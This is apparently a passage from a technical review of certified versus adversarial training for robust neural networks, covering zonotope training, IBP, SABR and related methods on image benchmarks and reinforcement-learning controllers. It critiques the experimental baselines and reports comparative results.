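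### A coarse attack

The values in the PGD column may be too high for every method, because Koller and colleagues tested with 40 steps of size 0.01 on all datasets. This step size is sensible on MNIST, where the radius is 0.1. On CIFAR-10 the radius is only 0.0078, which is smaller than a single step. A step meant to move a feature back slightly from the edge of the perturbation set will therefore overshoot the feature's original value.

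On TinyImageNet, a step of 0.01 is longer than the full width of the perturbation set, which is 0.0078. Each step therefore moves every feature with a nonzero gradient to one end of its range, so PGD jumps between corners of the set and can't search the space between them. TRADES and SABR used a finer attack in training, which started with a step of half the radius and later reduced it twice by a factor of ten.

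This flaw is probably less serious than it sounds. At a small radius, a network is often close to linear inside the perturbation set, and the worst point for a linear function is a corner. But these results don't show how many more errors a finer attack would have found, and Koller and colleagues did not run AutoAttack.

A better attack would probably lower the accuracy of TRADES more than that of zonotope training, since gradients are less reliable in adversarially trained networks, but the drop would have to be at least 12 points larger to reverse their order. In De Palma's experiments, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network still had 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, so a figure in the sixties for TRADES is believable. This support is only indirect because that network was larger.

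### A verifier that suits one method

Koller and colleagues limited verification to one zonotope pass because they wanted networks that anyone can verify in polynomial time. Verifying an MNIST image took them about 0.18 seconds, compared with up to 12 seconds for networks trained with SABR and verified with branch and bound.

The choice nevertheless puts SABR at a disadvantage. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), who introduced SABR in *Certified Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with boxes of different sizes and certified them with three verifiers. With the full box, which is ordinary IBP training, the verifiers gave similar results. As the box shrank, clean accuracy rose and the accuracy certified by intervals fell quickly. Smaller boxes raised certified accuracy only under branch and bound, and only until the box became too small. Under DeepPoly, which computes sloped linear bounds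 in one pass, certified accuracy fell less than it did with intervals but never improved.

Koller and colleagues used SABR's published box size for CIFAR-10, which its inventors had chosen for verification with branch and bound. Tuning the box size for a single zonotope pass would have made a fairer test of fast verification, and a larger box would probably have done better. The loss in zonotope training, by contrast, directly shrinks the zonotope that the verifier computes.

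The verifier accounts for at most part of SABR's shortfall. The SABR network withstood PGD on 48.04% of images, so no verifier could certify more than that, and branch and bound could have added at most 8 points. For zonotope training, the same limit leaves room for 17 points. On CIFAR-10, restricting the verifier to one pass may therefore have lowered certified accuracy more for zonotope training than for SABR.

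### Weak baselines

The larger problem is that the SABR network performed poorly even before verification. The next table compares Koller and colleagues' results with published results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The published networks are larger, and their figures come from single networks instead of averages.

| Network | Clean | Certified | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope training | 63.87% | 37.79% | one zonotope pass |
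| SABR, by Koller and colleagues | 54.20% | 39.96% | one zonotope pass |
| SABR, by Müller and colleagues | 79.24% | 62.84% | branch and bound |
| IBP, by Shi and colleagues | 66.84% | 52.85% | one interval pass |

SABR's clean accuracy is 25 points lower in the comparison than in the original paper. Clean accuracy doesn't depend on the verifier, so the cause must be the training or the network. Koller and colleagues write that they validated their implementations by reproducing published results, which makes a simple programming error unlikely. The smaller network is an obvious possible cause. The schedule is another, since the CIFAR-10 runs had 40 warm-up epochs, whereas Müller and colleagues used one epoch of ordinary training before they began to raise the radius. The missing warm-up penalties may also have contributed, although they added only about two points of certified accuracy when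 Shi and colleagues tested them at 8/255.

The last row is a bigger problem for the case for zonotope training. The older IBP network was verified with an interval pass, an even simpler polynomial-time method than a zonotope pass, and had 15 points more certified accuracy and 3 points more clean accuracy than zonotope training. IBP also had higher certified accuracy on MNIST, the one dataset where zonotope training led the comparison. Shi and colleagues had certified 97.95% of images there with IBP, while the fast-verified accuracy of zonotope training stayed below 97.1%.

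Network size may explain part of this. A larger network might help zonotope training too, and Koller and colleagues say that their networks are smaller than those in the literature. Tuning also differed. They chose τ separately for each dataset, with values that differ by a factor of 20, but took most settings for the rival methods from papers that used other networks. Given how much Kaulen and colleagues later gained from tuning alone, borrowed settings can easily distort the comparison.

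In an early version of the paper, Koller and colleagues claimed that networks from zonotope training "consistently match or outperform" those from the best robust training methods. In the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, they claim "competitive performance" instead. The weaker claim is fair for the networks they trained themselves, at least on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it doesn't hold against the best published networks.

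### Small output sets, large Lipschitz constants

Koller and colleagues found that on MNIST, the TRADES network had by far the largest output sets but the smallest Lipschitz constant. These results seem to contradict each other, because the network that reacts least to changes in its input should have small output sets.

This is partly because the output sets are enclosures, which include approximation errors as well as real outputs. Each unstable ReLU adds an error, and adversarial training leaves many ReLUs unstable. Using interval bounds at 2/255, Müller and colleagues found that 65.5% of units in CIFAR-10 networks were unstable after PGD training, compared with 3.67% after SABR and 1.18% after IBP. If the TRADES network resembles the PGD network, most of its output set may consist of outputs it can never produce.

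The two measurements also cover different inputs, since an output set describes the network near one test image and a Lipschitz constant must hold for every input. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1 in the perturbation set, a unit that computes ReLU(100x − 200) is always off there and adds nothing to the output set, but its slope is 100 for any x above 2. Set-based training can therefore shrink the output set by switching such units off near the data, without shrinking their weights.

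Constants as large as these are typical of bounds that multiply the largest amplification of each layer. Such a product counts the weights of every unit, whether or not it is ever on, and it assumes that the worst direction of one layer feeds into the worst direction of the next. Müller and colleagues list the largest sum of absolute weights per neuron in each of the seven layers of their CIFAR-10 networks. Multiplying the seven figures gives an upper bound on the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant:

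| Training | First layer | Fifth layer | Last layer | Product of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 12.50 | 61.31 | 47.29 | 4.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| SABR | 2.36 | 39.71 | 42.06 | 1.6 × 10⁹ |
| IBP | 2.74 | 272.52 | 113.65 | 7.6 × 10¹⁰ |

The IBP network has the highest Lipschitz bound, even though its intervals are much tighter than those of the PGD network. Its early layers amplify changes very little, but some of its later layers amplify them a great deal. This supports the idea that a network can have both small output sets and a large Lipschitz bound.

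This explanation is only partial. The bounds for IBP and PGD differ by less than a factor of two, while the constants that Koller and colleagues report for IBP and TRADES differ by a factor of over 10⁸. SABR doesn't fit the explanation either, since it has the lowest bound in this table but one of the two highest constants on MNIST.

### What the ablations isolate

To save computation, Koller and colleagues ran most of their ablations on MNIST with a small network of two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. In the most informative ablation, they kept the loss the same and changed the method for enclosing the outputs. The table gives the average results and their spread across runs.

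| Enclosure during training | Clean | PGD | Fast-verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope, new band | 97.57 ± 0.06% | 95.14 ± 0.24% | 93.28 ± 0.88% |
| Zonotope, Singh's band | 97.55 ± 0.10% | 95.07 ± 0.21% | 93.19 ± 0.58% |
| Intervals | 92.83 ± 0.63% | 73.51 ± 2.26% | 0.16 ± 0.12% |

Koller and colleagues present their band as one of the paper's main contributions and report that it "produces the best results". In this test, the results for the two bands were within a tenth of a point of each other, much less than the spread between runs, so the data do not show that their band trains better networks. It may still help with other activation functions or in deeper networks, where errors build up over more layers.

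The method collapsed when it used intervals instead of zonotopes. Koller and colleagues blame the large approximation errors of IBP, but these can't fully explain the failure, because ordinary IBP training on MNIST has the same errors and produces networks that can be certified with intervals on almost 98% of images. The failure came from combining intervals with a penalty on the size of the output set. This penalty applies equally in all directions, whereas ordinary IBP training penalises only the outputs that could lead to misclassification. Such a size penalty seems to need an enclosure that follows the dependence between neurons. The ablation is good evidence that zonotopes are necessary for this loss, but no evidence that they outperform intervals in general.

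The table compares different enclosures, so it can't show whether training on the whole output set is better than training on its worst point. Isolating the effect of the gradient sets would require keeping the zonotopes and replacing the size penalty with a worst-case loss, like those used in earlier zonotope methods.

As expected, larger values of the weight τ gave more robust networks. Koller and colleagues say their method adds only two settings to ordinary training, τ and the radius ε. They do not count the choice and number of attacks when the input set comes from attacks.

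Koller and colleagues also conclude that the smaller input set built from attacks performs better than the full ball, which would confirm what Müller and colleagues found for small boxes. But the two sets gave nearly the same accuracies, probably because MNIST with a small network is too easy to reveal the difference. On CIFAR-10, the position of the small set strongly affects certified accuracy. When Müller and colleagues centred SABR's box on the original image instead of an attack point, certified accuracy on 1,000 images fell from 61.0% to 27.4%. When they chose the centre with FGSM instead of PGD, it fell only to 58.2%. By analogy, FGSM should be good enough to build the zonotopes, although a zonotope around several attacks may behave differently from a box around one.

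### Larger networks and larger images

In an ablation on CIFAR-10, a smaller network had higher fast-verified accuracy than the six-layer network used in the main experiments. Larger networks can usually fit the data better, and Mao and colleagues found that wider networks mostly help IBP training.

One possible reason is that the verifier's single pass gives looser bounds for deeper networks, so the larger network could be just as robust as the smaller one but harder to prove robust. The larger network may instead train worse, because the sensitivity that Jovanović and colleagues described can grow with depth. Running branch and bound on both networks would help distinguish these explanations. If the larger network then had the higher certified robustness, the single pass's loose bounds would explain the earlier result.

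Zonotope training failed on TinyImageNet, with a fast-verified accuracy of 0.02%, or two images out of 10,000. A weak penalty is unlikely to be the cause, because the factor τ/ε was 25.5 times as large as on MNIST. Dividing the F-radius by the number of outputs does weaken the penalty when there are more classes, but if all outputs vary by the same amount, going from 10 classes to 200 shrinks the F-radius only by a factor of √20, or about 4.5.

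The number of features is a more likely cause. A 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288 features, compared with 784 for an MNIST image, so an input set built from a handful of attacks leaves out far more dimensions. The verifier still has to enclose the outputs of the whole ball. On MNIST, with fewer features and a much simpler task, the network may generalise from the directions covered in training to the rest.

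Fast verification can certify some images in TinyImageNet. Müller and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 17.87% for the IBP network of Shi and colleagues at the same radius, a figure obtained with interval bounds alone. IBP training encloses the whole ball at every step, however many features the image has.

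## When set-based losses resist strong attacks better than adversarial training

When no proof of robustness is needed, accuracy under strong attacks is the measure that matters, and adversarial training targets it directly. Adversarial training usually does better on this measure, as TRADES did against zonotope training on all four datasets. In a few experiments, however, set-based losses have resisted strong attacks better. Most of these experiments used small networks, few classes and large perturbations, and the networks trained with set-based losses had much lower clean accuracy.

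### Conflicting early results

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues compared IBP with PGD training under a PGD attack of 200 steps and ten restarts. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the IBP network classified 34.77% of images correctly under attack, compared with 24.05% for the PGD-trained network. IBP's clean accuracy was 49.49%, about 30 points below the PGD-trained network's. PGD training was more accurate under attack in the other seven combinations of dataset and radius: MNIST at four radii, SVHN, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

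The PGD-trained network was also a weak baseline. Under a 20-step attack, the large IBP network had 39.9% accuracy, but the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had already reached 47.04%. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to the network sizes they tested. The training schedule may partly explain the weak baseline, because Gowal and colleagues gave PGD training the same learning-rate schedule as IBP, which ran for 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10. Long adversarial training often makes a network less robust on new images, which is called robust overfitting. Gowal and colleagues suspected overfitting in their largest PGD-trained MNIST network, which did worse than a smaller one.

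*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion. It compared adversarial training, using ten steps of APGD, with four set-based methods: the Wong–Kolter relaxation, CROWN-IBP, plain IBP, and IBP with Shi and colleagues' recipe. It left out SABR and the other mixed losses. The table shows accuracy under an extended version of AutoAttack for ℓ∞ perturbations.

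| Setting | Adversarial | Wong–Kolter | CROWN-IBP | IBP, Shi's recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.9% | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 62.2% | 57.3% | 50.2% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 49.4% | 39.1% | 36.0% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 30.2% | 22.5% | 32.7% | 32.5% |

De Bartolomeis and colleagues conclude that set-based training usually lowers both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Their TinyImageNet results support this, with gaps of up to 35 points in clean accuracy and 20 points under attack. But in the same table, Shi's training method beat adversarial training on MNIST at every radius, and two interval methods beat it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where IBP had also beaten it in 2018.

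These results don't isolate the effect of the training loss, whether they favour set-based or adversarial training. The methods also used different optimisers and schedules, with training on CIFAR-10 ranging from 60 epochs for Wong–Kolter to 2,000 for CROWN-IBP. The adversarial baseline was also weak, and its 30.2% accuracy at 8/255 is far below what later studies got from adversarial training on other small networks.

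Set-based training did worst against ℓ2 perturbations. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, adversarial training kept 70.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 55.3% for Wong–Kolter, 32.0% for plain IBP and 15.1% for Shi's recipe. Wong–Kolter, which uses the tightest relaxation of the three set-based methods, was more accurate than the two interval methods, as it also was on CIFAR-10 at the small ℓ∞ radius.

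### A proposed cause of the gap

To explain the gap, De Bartolomeis and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. They allowed perturbations only along k random orthogonal directions, so they could find the worst perturbation almost exactly by searching along each line. As k increased, at least one direction was more likely to point toward the decision boundary, and the gap between adversarial training and the Wong–Kolter method grew to as much as 25 percentage points in clean accuracy and 45 under attack. On CIFAR-10, the same experiment produced gaps of up to 15 points in clean accuracy and 5 under attack.

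The gap also grew when De Bartolomeis and colleagues enlarged the radius or moved the spheres closer together. All three changes increased the number of unstable ReLUs during training, where relaxations are loosest. They suggest that a loose enclosure reaches across the decision boundary and so penalises networks that are already robust. They could not change the number of unstable ReLUs while holding everything else fixed, so the evidence for this explanation is correlational.

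A larger radius weakens Wong–Kolter training relative to adversarial training but strengthens interval (IBP) training. In the CIFAR-10 results above, adversarial training led Wong–Kolter by 4.9 points at 2/255 and by 7.7 points at 8/255. Its lead over Shi's IBP recipe fell from 9.8 points to 7.9 at 4/255, and at 8/255 it trailed by 2.3 points. The difference arises because the Wong–Kolter relaxation trains poorly at large radii, whereas IBP training produces networks whose interval bounds are nearly exact.

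### The CTBENCH comparison

CTBENCH, by Mao and colleagues, provides a fairer comparison because it trained every method under the same conditions. The methods included PGD training and EDAC, an adversarial method that uses an extra gradient step to improve robustness on new images. The table compares the accuracy of these two under attack with that of the best set-based method in each setting.

| Setting | PGD training | EDAC | Best set-based method |
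|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97% | 98.95% | 98.58% (TAPS) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 95.02% | 94.66% (TAPS) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 72.42% | 67.69% (MTL-IBP) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.93% | 42.48% | 36.11% (SABR) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 33.16% | 28.49% (MTL-IBP) |

Set-based methods beat PGD training at the two large radii, but EDAC did better than either. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SABR led PGD training by only 0.18 points, far too little to mean much in a single run, and trailed EDAC by more than six points. SABR's clean accuracy was also 26 points lower than PGD training's.

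Mao and colleagues also used different attacks on the two kinds of network. They tested adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack and set-trained networks with PGD followed by a branch-and-bound search. They describe the latter attack as slightly stronger on set-trained networks, so the difference probably did not favour those networks. They had also tuned the set-based methods for certified accuracy, which may have reduced accuracy under attack.

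### Why single-step attacks fail

*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, by De Palma and colleagues, tests set-based losses tuned for accuracy under attack. It starts with catastrophic overfitting, the sudden failure of training with single-step attacks.

For example, suppose the loss is 0.1 at the original input x, rises to 3 halfway to a corner of the perturbation set and falls back to 0.1 at the corner. The gradient at x points toward the corner, so FGSM steps there, where the loss is only 0.1. Training on that point does not lower the peak in between. Training can therefore reduce the training loss by curving the loss surface inside the perturbation set, without making the network more robust.

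De Palma and colleagues reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network with skip connections. At 8/255, accuracy under multi-step attacks dropped to nearly zero about halfway through 30 epochs of FGSM training. At 24/255, it was zero by the third epoch. Accuracy under FGSM on the training images jumped at the same time, which is the typical sign of catastrophic overfitting.

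The cheapest remedy is noise. N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds a random change η to the input before taking the gradient step:

x′ = x + η + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + η), y))

N-FGSM usually draws each entry of η from the interval between −2ε and 2ε. It does not clip the result, so x′ can lie up to 3ε from x. It needs no more computation than FGSM with a random start and works at moderate radii, but it too can collapse at large ones.

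Other remedies penalise the bending directly. GradAlign compares the gradient at x with the gradient at a randomly perturbed point:

1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) )

The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way. ELLE instead picks two random points a and b in the perturbation set and a point c = (1 − t)a + tb between them. It then penalises the difference between the loss at c and the value on a straight line:

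( L(c) − (1 − t) · L(a) − t · L(b) )²

In the example above, if a is x, b is the corner and c is halfway between them, the penalty is (3 − 0.1)², or 8.41. ELLE needs three more forward passes but, unlike GradAlign, doesn't require derivatives of gradients.

### Small enclosures as a remedy

Interval bounds offer another way to keep the network close to linear. De Palma and colleagues found that stronger attacks in training led to smaller IBP losses, even though the training never computed intervals. For CNN-7 at 24/255, the IBP loss was about 3.3 million after N-FGSM training, 213,000 after five-step PGD training (PGD-5) and 26,000 after ten-step training (PGD-10). They therefore tested whether lowering the bounds directly would make single-step training more robust, using two of the mixed losses, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP, and their own penalty, ForwAbs, which requires less computation.

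ForwAbs simplifies the interval calculation by leaving out the ReLUs. It starts with the width of the input box, 2ε for every feature, and multiplies by the absolute weights of each layer in turn:

δ₁ = 2ε · |W₁| · 1 and δₖ = |Wₖ| · δₖ₋₁

Here 1 is a vector of ones. After the last layer n, ForwAbs adds up the entries of δₙ and includes the sum in the loss:

L_attack + λ · (sum of the entries of δₙ)

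A ReLU never widens an interval, so δₙ is at least the width IBP computes. In the earlier example network, the input x lies in [−1, 1], the hidden weights are 1 and −1, and both output weights are 0.5. Both entries of δ₁ are 2, so δₙ is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. IBP gives a width of 1, and the true width is 0.5.

This looser measure, ForwAbs, needs only one forward pass, while IBP needs about two. Apart from the effect of batch normalisation, ForwAbs depends on the weights and ε but not on the image, so it is closely related to a penalty on an ℓ∞ Lipschitz bound. A plain penalty on the size of the weights did not have the same effect in De Palma and colleagues' tests, because it doesn't account for how the layers multiply one another.

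All three losses prevented catastrophic overfitting when De Palma and colleagues combined them with FGSM on PreActResNet18, at both 8/255 and 24/255. They also prevented it on a version of the network with a smooth activation function instead of ReLU. At 8/255, Exp-IBP prevented catastrophic overfitting only with very tight bounds, and the network was less robust than with the other two losses. Exp-IBP produced the most robust network of the three at 24/255.

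Using set-based losses to prevent a collapse is useful only if simpler remedies do worse. One simpler remedy is to test the network after every epoch and keep the best version. On CIFAR-10 at 20/255, this raised N-FGSM's average AutoAttack accuracy on held-out images from 10.34% to 12.80%, still below the final Exp-IBP (15.88%) and ForwAbs (14.22%) networks. On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, however, the best N-FGSM version reached 4.34%, slightly more than the final network from either set-based loss.

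On CIFAR-10, all three losses matched or beat ELLE under AutoAttack at radii of 20/255 and above, but on CIFAR-100, ELLE was clearly better at every radius. On SVHN at 12/255, MTL-IBP sometimes caused catastrophic overfitting, although N-FGSM alone did not.

### CNN-7 under AutoAttack

De Palma and colleagues then compared set-based losses with multi-step adversarial training. They trained CNN-7 for 160 epochs, a common schedule in set-based training, and raised the radius gradually over the first half of training. Exp-IBP and ForwAbs used N-FGSM for their attack points, and IBP used no attacks. The table gives average AutoAttack accuracy over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

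| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 40.14 ± 0.65% | 21.13 ± 0.60% | 15.14 ± 0.46% | 6.15 ± 0.16% |
| PGD-5 | 37.32 ± 0.71% | 18.19 ± 0.32% | 11.47 ± 0.29% | 5.52 ± 0.18% |
| N-FGSM | 37.76 ± 0.30% | 7.13 ± 11.43% | 0.23 ± 0.64% | 0.02 ± 0.06% |
| ForwAbs | 37.92 ± 0.08% | 17.61 ± 0.38% | 14.39 ± 0.16% | 4.31 ± 0.05% |
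| Exp-IBP | 38.44 ± 0.25% | 20.72 ± 1.54% | 14.79 ± 1.61% | 3.25 ± 0.44% |
| IBP | 29.43 ± 0.96% | 21.72 ± 0.68% | 16.73 ± 0.43% | 3.78 ± 0.16% |

On CIFAR-10, PGD-10 led IBP by more than ten points at 8/255 but trailed it by 1.6 points at 24/255. At 16/255, IBP had the higher average, but the confidence intervals overlap, so this is best read as a tie. On CIFAR-100, PGD-10 led every set-based loss.

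Exp-IBP beat PGD-5 at all three radii on CIFAR-10 while training with only single-step attacks. At 24/255, training it with five-step attacks instead raised its average from 14.79% to 16.45%, about the same as IBP. Set-based losses can therefore improve training with multi-step attacks too, at least in this setting.

The next table gives the clean accuracy of the same networks.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
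|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 77.07% | 58.44% | 39.99% | 23.56% |
| PGD-5 | 79.81% | 64.07% | 49.31% | 28.53% |
| N-FGSM | 77.28% | 62.38% | 57.46% | 29.07% |
| ForwAbs | 74.26% | 46.54% | 30.15% | 16.85% |
| Exp-IBP | 76.30% | 31.30% | 23.03% | 6.85% |
| IBP | 39.37% | 31.65% | 23.51% | 7.29% |

IBP's advantage at 24/255 came with a 16-point drop in clean accuracy. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label is correct on 10% of them, and no perturbation can change its output, so IBP's 16.73% and PGD-10's 15.14% are both modest. These networks are robust largely because they respond very little to their input. IBP's loss was 2.22, barely below the 2.30 that a network would get by giving all ten classes equal probability.

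IBP has two practical advantages here. At 24/255, intervals alone certified 16.56% of images for the IBP network, which is almost all of the images it classified correctly under attack. They certified none for the PGD-10 network. IBP also trains faster. In CTBENCH, training CNN-7 at 8/255 took about three hours with IBP, 18 hours with PGD and 36 hours with EDAC.

### What decides the outcome

IBP does better relative to adversarial training at larger radii, probably because the attacks used in training become less reliable. Increasing the number of PGD steps from five to ten raised AutoAttack accuracy by 2.8 points at 8/255 (a relative gain of 8%) and by 3.7 points at 24/255 (32%), where accuracy was much lower. IBP avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on finding the worst point. However, the gains also suggest that adversarial training may be able to improve on its PGD-10 result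 at 24/255. De Palma and colleagues did not test longer attacks, TRADES or EDAC.

Set-based losses work less well in deeper networks because the errors in the bounds multiply from layer to layer. The next table shows the average IBP loss before training at 24/255 and AutoAttack accuracy after a short 30-epoch schedule.

| Network | IBP loss before training | Exp-IBP | PGD-5 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
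| PreActResNet18 | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 13.67% | 12.39% | 15.83% |
| CNN-7 | 8.7 × 10⁵ | 14.50% | 13.29% | 16.03% |
| CNN-5 | 1.1 × 10⁴ | 15.26% | 12.94% | 15.28% |

The initial loss was more than 10¹⁰ times larger for PreActResNet18 than for CNN-7. PGD-10 led Exp-IBP by 2.2 points on PreActResNet18, the deepest network, by 1.5 on CNN-7 and by almost nothing on CNN-5. The trend fits the explanation, but the standard deviations reach 1.3 points, and PreActResNet18 also differs from the other two networks in its skip connections and width.

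An initial loss this large also affects which mixed loss one can use. A huge IBP loss dominates the sum in MTL-IBP but not the product in Exp-IBP. On PreActResNet18 at 8/255, De Palma and colleagues could raise the IBP weight only to about 10⁻⁶ for MTL-IBP, whereas Exp-IBP worked with a weight of 0.1. Pure IBP could not train this network with their short schedule.

More classes seem to favour adversarial training. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number and size of training images, but at the same radius IBP beat PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 and lost to it on CIFAR-100. De Palma and colleagues suggest that having more classes makes it harder to combine tight bounds with accuracy. CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10, and their experiments don't separate the two effects.

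The long schedule seems to have helped set-based training mostly by making adversarial training worse. When CNN-7 trained at 24/255 for 30 epochs instead of 160, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 15.14% to 16.03% for PGD-10 and from 11.47% to 13.29% for PGD-5, but fell slightly from 14.79% to 14.50% for Exp-IBP. The schedules also used different optimisers, so length may not be the only cause. With PGD-10 on its better schedule, IBP's lead over it shrinks from 1.6 to 0.7 points, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The study's clearest win for a set-based loss therefore depends partly on a schedule that doesn't suit adversarial training.

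The choice between tuning for attacks and tuning for proofs matters most at 8/255. Exp-IBP networks tuned for proofs use a weight of 0.5 on the intervals. For attacks, De Palma and colleagues chose 0.005, which gave 38.44% accuracy under AutoAttack and 76.30% clean accuracy. Among published mixed-loss networks tuned for proofs, the best accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.50%, and clean accuracies were about 54%. With a weight of 0.005, intervals could no longer certify any images. The gain over N-FGSM alone was only 0.7 points, so the intervals contributed little to the result.

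At 24/255, a weight of 0.75 gave the highest accuracy under attack, and the networks that resisted attacks best were also easy to verify. Tight bounds and resistance to attacks thus conflict at 8/255 but not at 24/255, at least on CIFAR-10 with CNN-7. A weight chosen for one radius can work badly at another, as on PreActResNet18, where weights tuned at 24/255 greatly reduced accuracy under attack at 12/255.

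Even networks tuned for provable robustness can resist strong attacks better than networks trained on a single-step attack, when the single-step training collapses. The next table compares the best AutoAttack accuracy among the published mixed-loss networks with the average for networks trained on the single-step attack alone. The single-step attack starts from a random point and takes one step of ten times the radius before clipping. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the mixed losses used a stronger, multi-step attack.

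| Setting | One-step attack alone | Best mixed loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 83.84% | 98.48% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.00% | 94.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 74.46% | 69.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.00% | 36.50% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.92% | 28.46% |

Where attack-only training collapsed in some or all runs, the mixed losses gave much more robustness. Attack-only training did not collapse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 or on TinyImageNet, and there it was at least as good as the mixed losses. This suggests that the interval term mainly prevents collapse and adds little robustness when attack-only training already works.

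### Large networks and generated images

The best adversarially trained networks use far more computation and data than any in these comparisons. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a very large network and adding images from a generative model to the training data. Exp-IBP reached about half that, 38.44%, with CNN-7. Much of the difference comes from scale, since PGD-10 adversarial training reached only 40.14% on the same small network.

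Set-based losses have yet to show a similar gain from scale. In an early ImageNet experiment, Gowal and colleagues trained a wide residual network with eight million parameters on 1,000 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images, at a radius of 1/255. PGD training reached 48.48% accuracy on clean images and 29.97% under attack, while IBP reached 15.96% and 9.12%. The small radius and the large number of classes both favour adversarial training, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of network size.

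Work from 2026 has narrowed but not closed this gap. De Palma's CC-DIST reached 18.35% accuracy under AutoAttack on the reduced ImageNet at the same radius, twice IBP's earlier figure under PGD. LipNeXt provides guarantees for networks with up to two billion parameters, but it gets them from Lipschitz limits instead of propagated sets.

A set-based loss for such large networks would have to handle bounds that explode with depth. Exp-IBP can handle them on PreActResNet18. In one run at 8/255, De Palma and colleagues found that the IBP loss fell from more than 10¹⁷ in the first epoch to 2.67 in the second, and after training they could certify almost 20% of held-out images using interval bounds. With bounds that tight, however, the network was much less accurate under attack than one trained with N-FGSM alone.

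## Controllers trained with sets or with attacks

A controller reads measurements from a system, such as the height and speed of a drone, and chooses an action, such as the thrust of the motors. Neural network controllers are in some ways easier to verify than image classifiers. Many have only two to eight inputs and a few dozen neurons, so a verifier can divide the whole input region into small pieces, which it can't do with thousands of pixels. But in control, unlike in classification, each action affects the next measurement, so an error at one step can grow over the following steps.

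Take a position x that should reach zero. At each step, a controller measures x with an error e of at most ε and moves the position by −k times the measurement. The next position is

x′ = (1 − k)x − ke

Without measurement errors, the distance to zero halves at every step for both k = 0.5 and k = 1.5. With errors, the position settles to within about ε of zero for k = 0.5, but only to within 3ε for k = 1.5.

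Looseness in a verifier's bounds also builds up over time. A verifier that uses plain intervals treats the position and the action as independent. For k = 0.5 and no measurement errors, it multiplies the width of the interval by 1.5 at each step, although the true width halves. After ten steps the interval is 58 times its starting width, while the true set has shrunk to a thousandth of that width. For k = 0.1 the interval grows only 2.6-fold, so loose bounds favour controllers that react weakly. A zonotope tracks the dependence between position and action and gives the exact result here. But in a neural network controller, every unstable ReLU adds an approximation error, which carries over into the next step.

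### Penalising the width of the actions

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The environment gives a reward after each action, and training maximises the return, the sum of rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Wendl and colleagues start from a standard algorithm, DDPG, which trains two networks. The actor maps each state to an action. The critic estimates the return of taking an action in a state, and its gradient indicates how the actor should change the action.

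These tasks have no class labels, so the worst-case cross-entropy of certified classifiers is not available. *BernBRS* (2026) solves this problem for another reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, by adding the width of the interval of possible actions to the loss. Wendl and colleagues also penalise width, but with zonotopes:

1. Enclose all perturbed versions of the observed state in a zonotope, the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε.
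2. Propagate it through the actor to get a zonotope A of possible actions.
3. Carry out the action at the centre of A, plus some random exploration, and store the result.
4. In the variant SA-SC (set-based actor, set-based critic), propagate the states and actions together through the critic to get a zonotope Q of estimated returns. The variant SA-PC (set-based actor, point-based critic) skips this step.
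5. Update both networks on random samples of the stored results.

In SA-SC, the critic minimises the regression loss

½(c − y)² + (η_Q/ε) · ln(width of Q)

Here c is the centre of Q, and the target y is the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The width is twice the sum of the absolute values of the generators, and η_Q sets the weight of the penalty.

The actor's gradient has two parts, as in zonotope training. The part for the centre of A is the ordinary policy gradient, which raises the estimated return. The part for the generators is

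−(η_μ/ε) · [ ω · ∇ ln(width of A) + (1 − ω) · ∇ ln(width of Q) ]

where both derivatives are with respect to the generators of A. If there are several actions, the first logarithm is a sum over all of them. Setting ω = 1 penalises every variation in the actions and gives SA-PC. With ω = 0, a variation matters only if it changes the estimated return.

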